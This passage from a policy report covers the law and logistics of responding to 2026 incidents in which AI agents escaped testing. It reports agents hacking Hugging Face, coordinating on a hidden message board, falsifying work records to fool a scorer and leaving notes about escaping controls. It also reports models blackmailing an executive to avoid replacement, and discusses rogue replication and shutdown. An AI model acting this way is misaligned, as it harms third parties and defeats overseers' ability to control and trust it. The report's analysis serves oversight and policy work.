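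When a developer cooperates, these powers add little to attribution. In July a subpoena could hardly have identified OpenAI's agents much faster than OpenAI did. Compulsion may matter more afterwards, when the company has reasons to be selective about what else it discloses. Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* reports that California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena as part of a wider inquiry. The state has since sued. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, which relays NBC News, the complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had made only 27 public. If the allegation is true, investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did, although OpenAI may have volunteered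 some of the information.

The powers matter far more if the operator is hostile or unknown. If a criminal group had carried out the same attack with a stolen model, Hugging Face would have had the same 17,000 events and the same outside storage account, but no company would have called on 20 July to say that the files matched. Hugging Face could have asked the storage provider for help, but American law generally forbids providers to show one customer's files to another company. The FBI could have ordered the provider to preserve the account, used a subpoena to find out who had opened it, and obtained a warrant for the files. If these led to a rented server, the FBI could have used the same powers there. A judge can sometimes also let the FBI search a computer remotely when its user has hidden its location.

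This is harder when the server is abroad. Members of the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime, must be able to preserve electronic evidence quickly for one another and keep a contact available day and night. The United States, Britain and Australia are members, but China and Russia are not. If a trail led to either country, American police would probably get little help, and the NSA's ability to spy abroad would be more useful than a subpoena.

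Foreign investigators may need American help in turn. If Australian police pursued the Medicare breach, the best evidence would be in OpenAI's records. An agreement with the United States lets Australian investigators send some data requests directly to American companies, but bars them from using it to target Americans, including American corporations. So they would have to rely on OpenAI's cooperation or make a formal request to the Justice Department, which can take months.

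Criminal investigation is also more complicated when an agent acted without instructions. While the attacker is unknown, investigators can easily persuade a judge that somebody has probably committed a crime. That becomes much harder once they learn that nobody intended the break-in. A former Justice Department official quoted in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) would not look to the main federal hacking law for a charge in such a case. Civil investigators, such as the FTC and state attorneys general, can demand documents without suspecting a crime, so after a breakout like July's they may be better placed than the FBI to find out what a developer knew.

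## Prosecution and deterrence

Once investigators know who or what carried out an attack, prosecutors must decide whether anyone committed a crime. That is usually straightforward if a person used an AI system to do harm. If an AI agent acted without instructions, it is hard to identify a defendant under American criminal law. So far, most of the legal action has come from state attorneys general and consumer-protection officials rather than the security agencies.

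### Misuse is ordinary crime

Someone who uses AI to steal money or break into a computer is as guilty as someone who does it by hand. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) predicts that when a user orders an AI agent to hack, courts will treat the agent as a tool, like any other program. It also says that Trump's June 2026 order created no new crimes but told the Justice Department to prioritize enforcing existing hacking laws against intrusions that use AI.

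Two federal cases show how prosecutors handle alleged crimes involving AI. In September 2024, prosecutors in New York charged the musician Michael Smith with wire fraud and money laundering under ordinary laws. They alleged that he used AI to produce hundreds of thousands of songs and automated accounts to stream them billions of times, earning more than $10 million in royalties. In late 2025, prosecutors in Virginia charged twin brothers Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter over the deletion of about 96 databases of government information just after a contractor fired them. They alleged that Muneeb deleted a Homeland Security database and, a minute later, asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs. The tool was a small part of the alleged crime, but his question is valuable evidence because it suggests that he knew he was doing something wrong.

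The main difficulty in prosecuting misuse is catching the culprit. In March 2025, the Justice Department charged 12 Chinese nationals with hacking for their government, and none of them was in custody. The state-sponsored hackers who used Claude later that year are probably just as hard to arrest. An indictment can still make travel risky for a hacker. In July 2025, for example, Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan at the request of the United States.

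### The missing guilty mind

Most serious crimes require mens rea, a guilty state of mind, and the law recognises several degrees of it. A person may intend a result or know that it will happen. A reckless person is aware of a serious risk and takes it anyway, while a negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) sets a high standard for prosecution. Its broadest offence applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access" and thereby obtains information. According to the Justice Department's manual, which Johnson quotes, prosecutors should expect to show that the accused knew, while using the computer, the facts that made the access unauthorized.

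In the Hugging Face attack, the agents broke in, and the records of their reasoning suggest that they were pursuing a goal. But only people and organisations can commit federal crimes, and an AI agent is neither. OpenAI and its staff can commit them, but nobody there knew that the agents were inside Hugging Face until a week after the attack had ended, so a prosecutor would have nobody to charge who had intended the intrusion.

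Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators in September 2026 that this looks absurd. If you replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on the attack, he said, they would read like an indictment that included a confession. The comparison fairly describes how serious the conduct was, but replacing the agent with an employee also adds the missing element, because a court can find that an employee had a guilty mind. Under American law, the company is then guilty too if the employee committed the crime as part of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit.

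One offence in the CFAA applies to a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". Recklessness is enough for the damage, but the prosecutor must still prove that the access was intentional.

### Could prosecutors charge the developer anyway?

Some lawyers think developers can no longer claim to be surprised. Elimu Kajunju, an attorney at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it didn't know they could. After several incidents, he would regard the next one as "at a minimum knowing". Alston & Bird also say it could matter if a company had ignored earlier warnings, disabled safety controls or given an agent excessive permissions. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after finding in July that agents had taken over one of its internal services.

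The legal doctrine that best fits this argument is wilful blindness, which stops people from escaping liability by taking care not to find out. Under *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 Supreme Court patent case, the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and must deliberately avoid learning of it, so recklessness isn't enough. On the public evidence, OpenAI's staff misunderstood the warnings or failed to connect them, which looks more like carelessness than deliberate avoidance. Knowing that something will happen eventually is also different from doing it knowingly. A haulage company knows that its lorries will sooner or later injure someone, but that does not make each accident an intentional assault. Kajunju's argument would be much stronger against a company that switched off its monitoring to avoid knowing what its agents were doing.

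Prosecutors might also try to combine what different employees knew. In a 1987 case against the Bank of New England, a federal appeals court let a jury do this when deciding whether the bank had knowingly broken the law. At OpenAI, one team had noticed in May that agents were getting onto the internet, and the people who handled the July takeover knew how capable the agents were. Together, these facts suggest that the company should have known its tests were unsafe. They do not show that it knew about the attack on Hugging Face, because none of its employees did.

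As of July 2026, when Alston & Bird reviewed the subject, no court had ruled on criminal liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act for hacking that an AI agent does on its own. Prosecutors could bring a test case, but losing it could make other companies less afraid of prosecution.

### Suing instead of prosecuting

Victims can also sue under the CFAA, and one case shows that judges are willing to apply it to AI agents. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. Alston & Bird report that a federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction because the access had continued after Amazon withdrew its permission, even though the customers had agreed to it. The injunction is on hold while Perplexity appeals. The case is less helpful to a victim like Hugging Face, because Perplexity built its product to visit Amazon and knew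 that Amazon objected, whereas OpenAI did not know where its agents were. The CFAA also expressly rules out lawsuits for the "negligent design or manufacture" of software.

A victim alleging that a developer was careless therefore has to use state law. In a negligence suit, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this caused harm, but does not have to prove intent. California has made such cases easier with a law that stops developers and users of AI from avoiding liability merely because the AI acted autonomously. Senator Hawley wants to go further and hold AI developers to the same standards as manufacturers of other products, according to *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026).

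Negligence law works best after an accident that hurts someone. Most of the known breakouts of 2026 did little measurable damage, so their victims have little to sue for. Many states limit negligence claims for purely financial losses. Developers can also try to pass the cost to their customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) describes a large provider's new commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Such a contract doesn't prevent an outsider from suing the developer, but it may determine who ultimately pays.

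State attorneys general and the FTC can sue without waiting for a victim to do so. Consumer-protection law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices, and officials usually need not prove that a company intended harm. A company that tells the public its tests are secure when they are not may be deceiving people, whatever its agents later do. Such a case avoids the problem of establishing a guilty mind because it rests on the company's own decisions and statements.

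### A bill to change the hacking law

Senators Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed changing federal law instead. Their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October 2026, would apply parts of the CFAA to operators who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss by hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* reports that developers could also face criminal and civil liability if they "knew, or had reason to know" that an agent could hack but failed to build in reasonable safeguards. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could ask a court to stop them.

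This would fill most of the gap, since a prosecutor would no longer need to find anyone who intended the break-in. The law would also be severe, because "had reason to know" is close to a negligence standard and Murphy says executives could go to prison. Every leading developer has reason to know that its best models can hack, so trials would probably depend on which safeguards were reasonable, and engineers do not yet agree on that. Leonard Bailey, a former Justice Department official, told Johnson it was unclear whether amending the CFAA would help, because such laws are supposed to be neutral about technology.

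The bill has little chance of passing before the current Congress ends in January 2027, and Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation.

### What the authorities have done so far

The Justice Department has not charged any AI developer, but it has a Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in a memorandum of 13 October 2026 and the department announced on 5 November. According to National Law Review, the task force is to organise the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, prevent overlapping investigations, recommend priorities, and write guidance on prosecutions and on judging companies' compliance. The memorandum's targets are foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies that commit fraud "or other unlawful conduct". Nearly all of these are cases of misuse, although "other unlawful conduct" is broad enough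 to include a careless developer.

Prosecutors must notify the task force, if it asks, when they open an AI investigation and before they bring charges or settle a case. They can skip this step in urgent situations, such as when they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov. Lawyers writing in National Law Review think the process could slow investigations, and note that it gives companies' lawyers another place to make their case. Stephen Weiss, one of the task force's leaders, has said the department plans to use its legal tools as a deterrent and to press companies to maintain internal safeguards.

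The task force also absorbed a group that Blanche's predecessor, Pam Bondi, had set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. This is awkward because the states have so far been more active against developers than the federal government has.

In early August, 15 state attorneys general, all Republicans, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Stan (2026), in *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*, reports that they told the company to preserve its records, including any notes that an agent had left "for future versions of itself" about escaping its controls. They also called on OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and stop the tests until it could show they were safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The letter was not a court order, but it carries some legal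 weight because a company that destroys evidence after such a warning can get into serious trouble.

California's Democratic attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and followed it with a subpoena. He said developers are responsible for preventing cyberattacks by their models both during testing and after release (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued OpenAI, the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks, according to Reuters (*California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*).

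In *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California Attorney General Bonta argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew its models were dangerous and chose to test them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He accuses the company of violating the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards, and of creating a public nuisance through its testing, but not of hacking. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares, such as the use of a road. California has applied the idea broadly before. In 2019, three companies that had promoted lead paint agreed to pay $305 million after local governments sued them for public nuisance. Courts elsewhere have been more cautious, and Oklahoma's highest court rejected a similar case against an opioid maker in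 2021.

Bonta also says that OpenAI obstructed his investigation. He complains that it answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). OpenAI told CBS News that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI company has found, and that it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). No court has yet ruled on either side's claims.

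An official confirmed on 30 September that the FTC is looking into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Reuters described the inquiry as the first official US enforcement action to examine rogue AI agents. The FTC has not announced any findings. It generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, but it can seek an order and then penalties if the company disobeys it.

No American prosecutor appears to have announced a criminal charge over an unauthorised action by an AI agent, and no developer appears to have settled a government case about one. AI agents reportedly tried to hack the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, so the federal government has a direct interest in such cases.

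### When does a penalty deter?

Deterrence depends on what a potential offender expects to lose. Suppose a developer could prevent a breakout by spending $5 million on better isolation for its tests, and the penalty for a breakout is $10 million. If there is a 30% chance that the authorities detect the breakout and impose the penalty, the expected penalty is $3 million, and a company that cares only about money will take the risk. If the chance is 90%, the expected penalty is $9 million, and the same company will pay for the isolation. The two costs are equal at 50%.

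The government could instead keep the 30% chance and raise the penalty above about $16.7 million. Research on ordinary crime suggests this would be less effective. Criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in a 2013 review that people respond more to the likelihood of being caught than to the length of the sentence. Reporting duties may therefore strengthen deterrence even if penalties stay the same.

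The example favors deterrence by assuming that a breakout is certain without the precaution and that every breakout the authorities detect leads to a penalty. The next table relaxes these assumptions one at a time.

| Chance of a breakout without the precaution | Chance of detection | Chance that detection leads to the penalty | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 100% | $3 million |
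| 100% | 90% | 100% | $9 million |
| 100% | 90% | 10% | $900,000 |
| 20% | 90% | 100% | $1.8 million |

The $5 million precaution is worth buying only in the second row. The third row resembles the situation under the CFAA, where the authorities may know exactly what happened and still be unable to prove intent. In the fourth row, the company believes that its agents will probably behave. Unlike a burglar, who knows whether he is going to commit a burglary, a developer has to estimate the chance that its agents will do something it never wanted, and that estimate may be too low.

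Penalties vary widely. The usual maximum fine for a company convicted of a federal felony is $500,000 for each offence, or twice the gain or loss if that is more. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day searching its records for incidents. In California, Bonta is seeking $2,500 for each violation from each of two defendants, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The total would be $400,000 if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but it could be far larger if the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of medical implants, at $1,250 per violation.

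The other remedies Bonta wants may deter OpenAI more than the fines. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that he has asked the court to order changes to the company's testing and make it give up any profits from the practices he calls unsafe. An order that delayed a new model by several months could cost far more than the fines. Criminal liability would add another kind of pressure, because executives would have to serve any prison sentence themselves and could not pass it on to shareholders as they can a fine.

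In September, OpenAI published a new framework for disclosing incidents, after the 15 states had written to it and before California sued. Outsiders cannot tell how much of this was due to legal pressure and how much to embarrassment or a sincere wish to do better.

### Why the threat does not reach the AI system

The threat of punishment deters people because they know about it, want to avoid the punishment and can change their behaviour to do so. There is no good reason to expect it to deter an AI system. An AI agent has no money or liberty to lose, and it loses nothing when its developer is fined. Its behaviour comes mainly from its training and instructions. A developer can train a model to obey the law, and fear of a penalty may persuade the developer to do so, but the penalty is then deterring the developer rather than the model.

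Some systems respond to the prospect of being caught or replaced, though not always in a helpful way. OpenAI's agents expected the automated scorer to check their work, and some falsified the records of what they had done. In experiments Anthropic published in June 2025, models from several developers were placed in a fictional company and sometimes resorted to blackmail when they learned that an executive planned to replace them. These situations were artificial and don't show that the models were afraid, but they suggest that a system sensitive to threats might hide its actions or resist instead of behaving better.

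The law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed giving advanced AI systems limited rights to own property and make contracts, partly so that the systems would have something to lose. This could make sense for a future system with stable goals of its own. It would not have helped in July 2026, when agents that existed only during a test attacked a company to learn how a scorer worked.

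### Pressure on developers is the point

Supporters of liability can reply that it is meant to deter developers, not the AI itself. Senator Hawley argues in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that an AI agent is a product, and that companies would "pay a little bit more attention" to training it if they knew they would be liable for what it did. He is probably right. Developers choose the safeguards, the test environment and the release date, and the warnings before the Hugging Face attack suggest that more attention would have helped.

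How much liability achieves depends on whether the developer knows how to prevent a breakout. On 20 September, after OpenAI had strengthened its security, another agent escaped from its test environment and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the complaint. Liability gives a company a reason to look for better safeguards, but the company may not find them. It might also lead the company to delay training a more capable model, if the expected penalty outweighs the advantage of building it first.

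The threat is weakest for the largest disasters, since a company cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion faces a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage to society is $10 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. It would refuse to spend $2 billion on a precaution that would prevent the disaster, although the expected benefit to society is five times the cost. Gabriel Weil, another law professor, suggested in 2024 that courts should award extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. A developer would then pay for the risk of a disaster while it was still able to pay. But judges would have to guess how close each incident came to catastrophe, and they have not yet had any such cases to decide.

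Pressure on the developer also does nothing about a stolen model, because the developer no longer controls the stolen copy. The thief is already breaking the law and may be in a country that does not extradite its citizens. A lawsuit against the developer will not shut down an agent that is already running on someone else's server.

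## Containment: stopping a system outside its operator's control

Containment means stopping or isolating an AI system that is already acting outside its operator's control. The available measures range from a company switching off its own model to a government damaging the world's electronics or communications to stop a system it cannot find. The more drastic measures can reach more systems, but they generally take longer to arrange and do more harm to bystanders.

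| Measure | Who can order it | Time needed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown by the operator | The operator | Minutes to hours | Lost work and interrupted service |
| Disconnection by a cloud or network provider | The provider, or a judge | Minutes to hours, or days with a court order | Other customers may lose service |
| Seizure of servers | A judge, at the FBI's request | Days to weeks, mostly to find them | Loss of equipment and data, sometimes other people's |
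| Remote removal of software | A judge, at the FBI's request | Weeks to months | The government enters private computers |
| Emergency powers over communications | The president | Hours to order, unknown to carry out | Severe economic harm and some danger to life |
| Global technical measures | The president, probably with other governments | Unknown | Possibly catastrophic |

The times are rough estimates, counted from when somebody notices the problem. No government is known to have used either of the last two measures against an AI system.

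### Shutdown by the operator

An AI agent consists of a model and a harness, the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools. The operator can stop the harness, cancel the agent's passwords or stop the model from responding. Telling the agent to stop is less reliable because it may keep using its tools. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* therefore recommends "stand-down drills", in which an organisation orders its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are doing nothing. The drills should involve groups of agents, because a test of one agent might not have revealed how OpenAI's agents cooperated in July.

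Other industries have long had emergency shutdown systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) gives the example of refineries and chemical plants, where these systems halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery can use pressure and temperature as warning signs, but no equally simple measurement shows that an agent has exceeded its instructions. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents within an hour, but only after they had misbehaved for three days, so a faster switch would have made little difference.

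The October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA mainly covers this lowest rung. It sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It recommends that companies decide in advance how to respond to particular scenarios, automate those responses where they can, and build ways to block or terminate an agent quickly. It also recommends that they define and score "near-misses", events that could easily have become control incidents.

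The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* recommends that a company's shutdown policy cover failures of its monitoring system as well as misbehaviour by its agents. This is sensible, because a company that cannot see what its agents are doing cannot tell whether they need stopping. It also recommends that the company preserve the model's weights and the computing environment for investigators after a shutdown, and check that its monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms all work before restarting.

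This last step might have helped in July. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over an internal service, and the attack on Hugging Face began four days later. A careful check before restarting could have uncovered the agents' message board, but only if staff had known to look for one.

The practices also include coordinating with affected parties and voluntarily sharing information about control incidents with the NSA and CAISI (now called CAISSI in official documents). But they are written for companies that train, test or use AI agents. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that this leaves victims exposed. A victim can block an agent from its own network but cannot switch it off, and may not know whom to call.

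No security agency has clear power to order the operator to act. In July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers of the most powerful systems to maintain the technical ability to halt them. A Senate bill announced in September proposes an "emergency button", according to IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*. Both bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

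The British government rejected a similar idea when Lord Clement-Jones proposed a kill switch amendment to a cybersecurity bill. Ministers replied that Britain could not simply turn AI off and that blocking models at home would not stop people from misusing them abroad. TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece, adds that no shutdown power would have prevented the tests in which Anthropic's models reached real systems, or the flood of malicious packages at RubyGems that researchers attributed to OpenAI's agents. That is true, but a shutdown power is meant to end incidents that have already started. The article's better argument is that large organisations run thousands of connected models and agents, and switching them all off to stop one agent could do more damage than that agent would.

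### Disconnection by providers

If a customer or a thief is operating the agent, someone else may have to stop it. If the agent depends on a model that the developer runs, the developer can cut off access, and the harness can do very little without the model. If the operator has a separate copy of the model, the company that rents out the server can suspend the account. Cloud contracts usually allow this without a court order, and it takes only minutes once the company knows which account to suspend. Network providers can also block traffic to and from the server.

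When a provider will not act voluntarily, a judge may order it to. Companies have used such orders against botnets, which are networks of infected computers that hackers control remotely. In 2010, Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to cut off 277 internet domains that hackers were using to control the Waledac botnet. The judge issued the order without first hearing from the hackers, who would otherwise have had time to move. A company or the government could ask for a similar order against an AI system if it could identify the accounts, addresses or domains to cut off.

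Cutting off an AI system's money may also help, because a system that rents its own computers has to pay for them. The October guidance lists unauthorised financial transactions among the things an agent might do in a control incident. A bank can freeze an account without access to the computers the agent is using, though the agent could keep running until its rental period ended.

Cutting off the electricity may be slower, although it sounds more decisive. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* that neither federal nor state officials could do it both quickly and lawfully. They think a power cut would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system running on hardware that officials can identify. If the companies involved refused to act, the government would realistically have to go to court. The Energy Secretary can give emergency orders to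 electricity companies, but Congress wrote those powers mainly to keep the power on.

Even a lawful order to cut grid power might not stop a system. Data centres have backup power, which kept them running in two recent events after they lost their grid connection. Officials would therefore have to disable the backup supply too, and at that point they could instead ask staff to disconnect the right machines. Colgan and colleagues call the grid "at best a weak backstop". They also criticise current proposals for concentrating on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to do it.

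### Seizure of servers

The FBI is more useful when the operator is a criminal or the provider is uncooperative. With a warrant, its agents can enter a building and seize the computers running a stolen model. A federal judge can approve a warrant by telephone within hours, so most of the delay comes from tracing the server and gathering enough evidence to justify the search. If the server is abroad, the FBI needs help from the local police.

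Unlike disconnection, seizure prevents the operator from reconnecting the machine. It also preserves evidence. However, several customers often share a physical server, so seizing one may interrupt a business unrelated to the crime. Seizure also does nothing about copies the FBI has not found.

### Remote removal under Rule 41

When malicious software is on hundreds of computers, the FBI can also seek a warrant to search them remotely. Until December 2016, judges could generally approve searches only in their own district. An amendment to Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, which governs search warrants, then allowed them to approve remote searches of computers elsewhere if someone has used technology to conceal the computers' location, or if investigators are looking into certain hacking crimes that have damaged computers in at least five districts. The FBI must make reasonable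 efforts to tell the owners about the search, but it can do so afterwards.

Judges have let the FBI use these warrants to delete malicious software as well as to search for it, as in the following three operations.

| Operation | US machines cleaned | Time before the first warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Web shells, 2021 | Hundreds | 38 days after Microsoft disclosed the attacks |
| Volt Typhoon botnet, 2023–24 | Hundreds | About six months after the first public warning about the hackers |
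| PlugX, 2024–25 | About 4,258 | About 11 months after researchers took over a control server |

A web shell is a small program that hackers leave on a server so they can get back in. In early 2021, hackers put web shells on tens of thousands of email servers running Microsoft Exchange. Most owners had removed them by April, but hundreds remained. The FBI deleted each remaining web shell by sending the server a command through the shell itself. It did not repair the flaw that had let the hackers in or look for other malicious software, so the owners still had to do both.

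Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, hid its attacks on American infrastructure behind a botnet of old home and office routers. In December 2023, the FBI deleted the botnet's software from hundreds of the routers and blocked them from contacting its controllers. Restarting a router removed the block and made the router vulnerable again. Researchers at the network company Lumen saw the hackers try to retake about 3,000 devices within days.

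The PlugX malware gave hackers control of Windows computers and could spread on USB sticks. The French security company Sekoia took over one of its control servers in September 2023 and found that PlugX had a built-in command to delete itself. French police began using the command in July 2024. The FBI tested the command to make sure it would not harm the computers, then obtained nine warrants to use it between August 2024 and January 2025. Whenever an infected American computer contacted the server, the server replied with the command.

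The FBI has worked on a larger scale when it controlled the whole network. In August 2023, it took over the servers behind Qakbot, a botnet that criminals used to spread ransomware, and made infected computers download a program that uninstalled the malware. The FBI and its partners had identified more than 700,000 infected computers worldwide. After long preparation, the removal took only days.

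### Why an AI system is not a botnet

In all these operations, the FBI removed the malicious software through the same channel that controlled it. An AI system that has copied itself may have no central server and no self-delete command. Investigators would then need another way into each machine. They would also have to test their removal tool first, because a faulty one could wreck thousands of innocent people's computers.

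Investigators would have fewer places to search for the most capable AI models than for PlugX or the router botnet, which ran on cheap equipment that almost anyone might own. These models need expensive specialised chips, most of which are in data centres whose owners keep records of their customers. Smaller models, however, can run on a good home computer.

Identifying a rogue AI agent may be harder than identifying PlugX. Nobody has a legitimate reason to keep PlugX running, so the FBI could delete every copy it reached. But if a rogue agent uses an open-weight model, thousands of businesses may have the same file for ordinary purposes. Investigators would have to find out what each copy was doing before deleting it. An AI system might also detect the removal effort and adapt, which PlugX could not do.

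Removal also faces a legal problem, because Rule 41 requires a connection with a crime, which is hard to show once investigators know that an AI agent acted without instructions. Its provision for damaged computers is narrower still, because it applies only to investigations under one part of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. An emergency exception might allow the FBI to act without a warrant if lives were in danger, but nobody has tested it on a removal of this kind. Congress could solve the problem by letting judges approve removal based on the danger, whether or not anyone has committed a crime.

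### The race between spread and removal

Agencies can contain a spreading AI system by removing copies only if they remove them faster than the system makes new ones. Suppose the number of copies doubles every five days, so that 100 copies become about 115 after one day. To keep the number steady, agencies must remove about 13% of all copies (15 of the 115) every day.

The next table shows how much the results depend on the doubling time. All the figures are illustrative and based on the assumption that only removal limits the spread.

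| Doubling time | Continuous growth per day | Share to remove daily to hold steady | Copies after 30 days, starting from one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 days | 35% | 29% | 32,768 |
| 5 days | 14% | 13% | 64 |
| 10 days | 7% | 7% | 8 |
| 30 days | 2% | 2% | 2 |

If the number of copies doubles every five days, removing 10% of them a day would only lengthen the doubling time to about 21 days. Removing 20% a day would halve the number about every eight days. At that rate, the agencies would need about seven weeks to remove the 64 copies that exist after 30 days. If they waited another 30 days to start, there would be 4,096 copies, and removal would take about 14 weeks.

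The FBI's record gives some idea of what pace is realistic. It removed PlugX from about 4,258 computers in roughly five months, or about 30 a day. If 13% of copies must be removed each day to keep their number steady, that pace could contain at most about 230 copies. A single copy that doubled every five days would become about 194 in 38 days, the time the FBI took to get its warrant for the web shells. The PlugX pace would be just enough at that point. If removal started a week later, there would be 512 copies and the FBI would fall behind.

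This comparison is a little unfair to the FBI, because the pace of the PlugX operation depended on how often infected computers contacted the server, and there was no emergency. The Qakbot operation shows that the FBI can clean far more machines when it controls a central server. The example also exaggerates the long-term growth of an advanced AI system, which would eventually run short of suitable chips or the money to rent them. But the last few copies may be much harder to find than the first few hundred, so the agencies might not be able to remove the same percentage every day.

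*The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, an analysis of self-spreading AI by Josh Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Elizabeth Barnes that METR published in November 2024, considers whether AI agents could earn money, obtain chips and avoid shutdown. It finds no decisive barrier to large-scale replication. It estimates, for example, that agents with 5% of the market in one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The paper predates the breakouts of 2026 and concerns systems that did not exist when it was written. It explains why a shortage of money might not stop the spread, but it does not establish what doubling time the FBI should plan for.

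### Emergency powers over communications

If an AI system were spreading faster than anyone could remove it, the government might try to cut the networks it was using. Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 gives the president some power to do this. The president can close or take over radio stations in a national emergency, but can do the same with wired communications only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. The government must compensate the owners.

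President Roosevelt used the section during the Second World War, but no president has used it to shut down the internet, and lawyers disagree about whether it allows this. A rogue AI system that belonged to no foreign state would also be an awkward basis for proclaiming a threat of war. A president might act anyway and leave the courts to rule later, but the network companies would have to decide whether to obey an order that might be illegal.

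A national internet shutdown is possible in some countries. In January 2011, Egypt's government cut off nearly all internet access within hours and kept it off for five days. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development estimated that this directly cost at least $90 million. But Egypt had only a few main providers, while the United States has thousands of networks, most of them privately owned. Americans also depend far more on the internet for payments, hospital records and food deliveries than Egyptians did in 2011.

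Smaller shutdowns would be less harmful, but the United States is poorly prepared for them. Smith and colleagues report that participants in the four runs of RAND's "robot insurgency" exercise rated the government's ability to shut down infected machines as poor. The participants did not know which infrastructure was most at risk, so they started from Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They would also have needed help from the machines' manufacturers, some of which are foreign.

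Some participants suggested building physical shutdown switches into robots and other connected machines, since a software switch might fail if an attacker had already taken over the machine. Participants in two of the runs worried about how such switches would affect security and civil rights. These worries are reasonable, because a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city could also be useful to a hostile state, or to a government that wanted to stop a protest.

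Participants in one run pointed out that the rogue agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks, so officials would need another secure way to coordinate their response. They would also need one to shut down the internet, even if the networks were uncompromised, because the people carrying out the shutdown normally communicate over the internet.

### Global technical measures

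*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened humanity. Vermeer, a scientist at RAND, looked for measures the country might be able to take quickly and alone, with worldwide effect. He assessed electromagnetic pulses, a shutdown of the global internet, and AI tools built to fight the rogue system.

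A nuclear weapon exploding high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics below. The field can peak at 50,000 volts per metre, enough to induce 500 volts in a one-centimetre antenna. But it would exceed 75% of its peak over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering the contiguous United States at that strength would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150.

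Even this might fail, because a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field tenfold, and data centres may be particularly well shielded. The pulses would probably do more damage to the electricity grid, which people also depend on. Other nuclear powers would see what looked like a nuclear first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that if officials knew which data centres were running the system, they would do better to cut the power to them.

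One way to shut down the internet worldwide would be to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that direct data, but most of these companies are outside the United States. Another would be to close the root servers of the domain name system, which translates names such as those of websites into numerical addresses. This would be easier to arrange because nine of the 12 organisations that operate the 13 root servers have their headquarters in the United States. However, most name lookups would still work for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records.

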